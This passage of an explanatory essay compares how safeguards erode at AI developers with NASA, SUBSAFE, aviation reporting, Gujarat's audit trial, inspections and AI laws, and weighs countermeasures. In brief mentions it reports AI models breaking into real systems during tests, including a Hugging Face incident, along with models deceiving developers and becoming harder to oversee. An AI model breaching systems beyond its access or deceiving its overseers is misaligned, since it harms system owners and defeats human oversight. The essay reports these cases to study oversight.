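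The improvements are also recent. NASA tightened its procedures after *Challenger*, but some of that protection had eroded by the time of *Columbia*. OpenAI's monitoring shares the features that made earlier safeguards vulnerable, because managers can measure its cost every day but can't see its benefit when nothing happens. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework. A binding requirement for the monitoring would be harder to drop quietly than an emergency measure.

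### Where the comparison breaks down

AI developers differ from NASA and Boeing in ways that partly help the argument and partly weaken it. Barkett and colleagues discuss three.

Failures in AI are harder to measure. An engineer could pull an O-ring from a booster and record how deeply it had burned, but developers have no equivalent way to measure a model's tendency to deceive them. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. Barkett and colleagues conclude that this makes erosion more worrying, because people cannot correct problems they cannot see. If nobody can measure the safety margin, neither critics nor companies can show whether it has shrunk.

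The second difference is that AI has no mature standard to depart from. Under NASA's specifications, hot gas should never have reached the rings, so a burned ring was a deviation from the first flight onward. AI developers are still working out which tests to run and how strict to be, so an early rule may have been a bad one, and revising it could be an improvement. Barkett and colleagues also warn that whatever companies do now may become the standard by default. For now, the best standard for comparison is each company's own earlier promises. This is unfair to companies that promised a lot, because a developer that never promised to pause cannot break that promise. Mistral, a French developer, came last in the AI Safety Index, and the reviewers' first advice to it was to publish a full framework.

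AI developers are also unusually aware of the risk. They employ large safety teams, and their leaders warn the public about the technology they sell. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness doesn't help if the organisation's structure stays the same, though they admit this is easier to assert than to check. Engineers at Thiokol knew about the problem with the seals and wrote memos about it, but they lacked the authority to stop a launch.

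Anthropic's rewrite shows that recognising pressure on safety judgements can both help and weaken a safeguard. Karnofsky recognised the pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments while he was working under it, whereas Lund at Thiokol noticed the reversed burden of proof only days later. The pressure came from the company's obligation to stop after a dangerous result, and the company relieved it by removing that obligation. Its staff can now report such a result more freely, but the company no longer has to stop when they do.

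## Countermeasures and the evidence for them

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because it had written the pledge itself. Other industries have tried to limit the power of people slowed down by a safeguard to change or remove it. Researchers have tested a few of these measures in controlled trials, which compare randomly chosen sites with similar sites that did not adopt the measure. Some measures have only a long history of use, so researchers cannot tell what would have happened without them, and some are supported only by argument.

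| Problem | Countermeasure | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Making the limits of safe operation visible | Argument only |
| Accepted warnings | An independent authority to stop work | Long record |
| Accepted warnings | No-fault reporting and independent investigation | Long record |
| Compromised checking | Auditors the company neither chooses nor pays | Controlled trial |
| Compromised checking | Government inspections | Controlled trial |
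| Competition | Common rules, insurance and peer oversight | Long record |
| Competition | A coordinated slowdown of AI development | Argument only |

### Making the limit visible

Rasmussen thought that if a safety margin were widened to counter drift, people would use up the extra margin. He cited radar and anti-lock car brakes as examples. Suppose new brakes slow a car 21% harder, and the driver responds by going 10% faster. The car still stops in the same distance once the brakes are on, but if it hits something before the driver can brake, it does so with 21% more energy. When people use up the margin, safety depends on how well they can recover after going too far, and a redesign can make recovery harder.

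Rasmussen preferred to make the limit visible and let people practise coping near it. He thought this could also save money, because working close to a known limit may be safer than relying on a large margin that erodes unpredictably. At Alaska Airlines, this approach might have meant recording and graphing every end-play measurement.

He called this the most promising approach but reported no trial of it. The approach also depends on good measurement. "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel," he wrote. This is a serious problem for AI developers because they cannot measure deception reliably.

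### The US Navy's submarine programme

Engineers who see a warning need someone with the power to act on it. The US Navy created such an authority after the submarine *Thresher* sank on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), given to Congress, reports that the submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last shipyard visit, inspectors tested 145 of them, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. Of those, 14% were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 were. The Navy believes at least one failed and flooded the engine room.

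Less than two months later the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme that covers only what keeps water out of a submarine and what brings it back to the surface if water gets in. Three separate offices share control:

- Programme managers handle cost and schedule.
- Technical authorities set the standards and decide on any exceptions.
- A safety office audits the work.

The Navy will not certify a submarine without signed records for every job on a critical part, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". The shipyard therefore has to prove that a submarine is safe, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that *Challenger* was unsafe to launch.

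NAVSEA's *USS Thresher* (2023) reports that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between the start of the First World War and 1963, and has lost only one since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. At the old rate of one every three years, the Navy would have lost about 20 more by 2023. SUBSAFE probably accounts for much of the drop, but not all of it, since the earlier losses include far cruder submarines.

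SUBSAFE itself began to erode. In the mid-1980s, after incidents involving certified parts, a senior review group found complacency "fostered by past success" and staff who treated standards as goals. The Navy had already ordered an evaluation in 1984 and made the safety office independent in 1985, so it caught the problem without losing a submarine. Its annual training now includes a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

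The Navy has also changed the list of parts that SUBSAFE covers, partly because submarines became better at recovering from flooding. The Navy says it can adapt the programme to new evidence without treating the requirements as negotiable.

### NASA's technical authority

The board that investigated *Columbia* named SUBSAFE as one of three models for NASA. It recommended an independent technical authority with complete control over technical requirements and any waivers. NASA responded by giving selected engineers personal authority over safety requirements. These engineers did not report to project managers, and the projects did not pay for their work. According to SpaceRef, a group monitoring the shuttle's return to flight concluded that this put a check on waivers free of budget and schedule pressure.

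About a year later, under a new administrator, NASA began moving the authority into its existing engineering departments. Project managers still could not change the safety requirements. The engineers who now held the authority knew the work better, but they were closer to the projects they had to check.

The shuttle flew 22 more times without a loss before NASA retired it in 2011. This is weak evidence of improvement, because even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 68%.

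More recent evidence is less encouraging. In February 2026 NASA reclassified the 2024 crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule as a mishap in its most serious category. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, blamed decision-making and leadership as well as technical faults, according to NASASpaceflight (2026). NASA also reports that its safety advisory panel counts technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, the panel wants this authority to be independent of cost and schedule, with consistent standards, enough resources and lasting support from leaders. The panel also worries that staff losses and uncertain budgets will weaken NASA's oversight.

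### Reporting near misses and investigating accidents

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected reports of near misses like United's since 1976. NASA runs it on behalf of the FAA and removes names from the reports before sharing them. The FAA generally does not penalise people for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

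The system addresses the failure that let operators at Three Mile Island repeat a mistake from another plant. But nobody has tested it in a trial, and the number of reports is a poor measure of its success. If pilots report 20% of 1,000 near misses, the system receives 200 reports. If near misses then fall to 600 and pilots report half of them, it receives 300, even though flying has become safer.

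The NTSB, America's independent accident investigator, does not regulate or fine airlines, so it has no past approvals to defend. It could therefore blame Boeing for the door-plug accident and criticise the FAA in the same report. But it can only recommend changes, and it usually investigates after someone has been hurt. Airlines' long safety record is consistent with the view that reporting and investigation help, but does not show how much they contributed.

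### Auditors the company does not choose

The best evidence for any of these measures comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, because auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for inaccurate reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

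Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee.
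- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the researchers also sent engineers to some of these plants to check how accurate the ordinary audits were.

The auditors' reports were very inaccurate. For example, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for fine particles from boilers, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors put 73% of plants just below the limit, compared with 19% in the engineers' measurements. Many auditors had probably not taken all the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant.

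Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. This suggests that the false reports came from the auditors' incentives rather than from a few dishonest firms.

The plants also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% reduction. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

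Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% where pollution was over ten times the limit. Accurate audits therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely.

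The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. They also warned that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors. Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software so that neither companies nor officials can pick the auditor.

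Bond ratings and New York's vehicle inspections share a flaw with Gujarat's old system, in that the customer chooses and pays the checker. The remedy may need adjusting for more complicated businesses. Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping an auditor for more than a year when a client's accounts take a long time to learn.

### Government inspections

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces randomly selected for safety inspections with 409 similar ones. According to the US Department of Labor's review of the study, injuries fell by 9.5% after an inspection and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. Sales, employment and business survival did not measurably change.

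The review rates the evidence as moderate rather than strong. The researchers did not have the full list that officials had drawn the workplaces from, so they had to choose the comparison group themselves.

A larger study did not have this problem. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a federal lottery that chose which of 13,251 dangerous workplaces to inspect from 2001 to 2010. Being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. The effect of an actual inspection was probably larger, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and visited about a quarter of the others in later years.

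*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimated that each inspection under the same programme prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. An inspection cost the government about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 per injury prevented. The paper also calculated that inspectors could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing better which workplaces to inspect.

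More inspections do not always help much. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate at some Indian plants, assigning the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly. They estimated that inspections the regulator targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Random assignment works well for choosing auditors because it takes the choice away from the company, but it wastes visits if inspectors already know which plants are worst. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator's information was poor, so a few random visits may still be worthwhile to find plants nobody suspects.

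### Rules, insurance and rivals who inspect each other

Common rules can stop companies from competing by cutting safety, but they may come too late. Rasmussen wrote that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop detailed requirements, and had therefore come to rely more on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. A general duty covers new technology immediately, but it leaves more to the company's judgment and is harder to enforce.

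Insurance can make it more expensive for companies to operate dangerously, even before an accident happens. The Mercatus Center cites an estimate that workers' compensation insurance, which is cheaper for employers with better safety records, reduced workplace deaths by 22%.

Liability works less well when a disaster's damage exceeds what the company that caused it can pay. Suppose a precaution costs $200 million and removes a 1% chance of $100 billion in damage. The precaution saves society an average of $1 billion. But a company that can lose only $10 billion saves an average of just $100 million, so it has no financial reason to take the precaution. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insured.

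After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to provide peer oversight. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant about every two years. INPO shares each plant's grade with the industry's chief executives but not with the public, and a bad grade can raise the plant's insurance premiums. The companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because a meltdown at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

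Reactors have since become more reliable, but federal regulation also became stricter, and many plants changed owners. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the federal regulator had caught the damage in time.

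### AI safety laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, made some of AI developers' voluntary promises enforceable. Its main requirements cover companies that train the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger.

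Under SB 53, a company can still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. It may encourage companies to promise less, because they can be punished only for breaking promises they have made. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 11 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

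New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

The European Union's rules have larger penalties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to show compliance. The code calls for outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for the company in the example above.

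Companies' own policies still matter under these laws. In May 2026, OpenAI explained how it would comply with the Californian and European rules and said that its own framework included practices beyond the legal requirements. The company could later weaken those practices without falling below the legal minimum.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the US Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and calling for a federal law that would override many of them. The order cannot repeal state laws by itself. The effect of a federal law on safety would depend on whether it was stricter or weaker than the state laws it replaced.

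In September 2026 Lehane was still urging Congress to pass national requirements, including common tests, independent assessments and incident reporting. He also endorsed two California bills that had passed the legislature and were awaiting the governor's signature. SB 813 would create a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence.

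Each of these measures resembles one that people have already tried elsewhere:

| AI measure | Closest older measure | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Workplace safety rules | Routine inspections and a fixed minimum standard |
| Whistleblower protection | Aviation's no-fault reporting | A shared collection of minor near misses |
| Outside evaluation under the EU code | Gujarat's old audit system | Evaluators whom the developer does not choose |
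| California's bills on auditors | Gujarat's rules for certifying auditors | Random assignment and payment from a central fund |
| Industry-led standards | INPO | Regular inspections by rivals, with grades that affect insurance costs |

Gujarat's experience suggests that certifying auditors is not enough if companies still choose and pay them. AI developers could instead pay into a central fund, and a public body could assign the auditors. But there are few qualified auditors to assign, and they would need access to closely guarded models.

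Current laws do not cover all near misses. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, although certain kinds of deception by a model also count. An incident like the break-in at Hugging Face might therefore not count. Lehane wants a law requiring companies to promptly notify an organisation if a model gets past its security and reaches protected systems or confidential information.

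### Slowing down together

After the *Thresher* sank, the Navy immediately restricted how deep all its submarines could dive until it understood the accident. No commander can give all AI developers such an order. Lehane has proposed shared standards for when development should slow or stop, and said OpenAI would work with other companies on voluntary standards even without government support.

If every developer slowed equally, none would fall behind. But each would gain by secretly keeping its original pace, so the others would need a way to check. They could monitor the large computing centres used for training, but it is harder to tell what a company is using its computers for than whether it is using them.

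An agreement could also break American antitrust law, which restricts deals in which competitors agree to limit output. A safety motive may not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that low bids would lead to dangerous work. Courts are usually more tolerant of shared technical standards, so an agreement on how to test models carries less legal risk than one on when to release them.

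Developers can reduce the legal risk by asking the Justice Department for its view in advance, lobbying together for a binding law, or asking Congress for an exemption. INPO is an imperfect precedent because most power companies had local monopolies when they founded it, so they had little to gain from using safety meetings to restrict competition. AI companies, by contrast, could use a joint slowdown to protect their profits.

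### Costs and objections

Safeguards can delay useful products. Suppose a new model would bring benefits worth $1 billion a month. A three-month pause to make a $100 billion disaster less likely would be worth its $3 billion cost only if it reduced the chance of that disaster by more than three percentage points. Nobody can estimate such figures well for AI, so people who accept this reasoning can still disagree about a particular pause.

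The tested measures were cheap by comparison. Gujarat's audits appear to have brought benefits several times their cost, and Levine (2012) told Congress that workplace inspections saved employers billions of dollars a year. But a factory can keep running while an auditor measures its waste, so these results provide little evidence about the cost of delaying a new technology.

Safety rules can also produce paperwork instead of safety. Gujarat's old audits were an extreme example, since plants paid for reports whose measurements may never have been taken. SUBSAFE also requires extensive paperwork, but its auditors inspect a sample of the installed equipment and watch work in progress. An AI developer's safety report would be more trustworthy if outsiders could repeat some of its tests.

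Large companies can afford these costs more easily. Spending $10 million a year on compliance would take 0.02% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion, but 10% for one earning $100 million. SB 53's revenue threshold spares smaller companies from most of its requirements. Lehane wants federal rules to apply only to the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems. Such limits protect new competitors, but a threshold based on revenue could also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

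Foreign rivals pose a harder problem. The EU can set conditions for any company that sells models in Europe, but neither it nor California can make a developer elsewhere slow its research. Lehane expects models from around the world, including ones anyone can download, to come closer to today's most advanced systems. If so, a slowdown limited to American companies would give them time to improve safeguards, but it would help less as foreign developers caught up.
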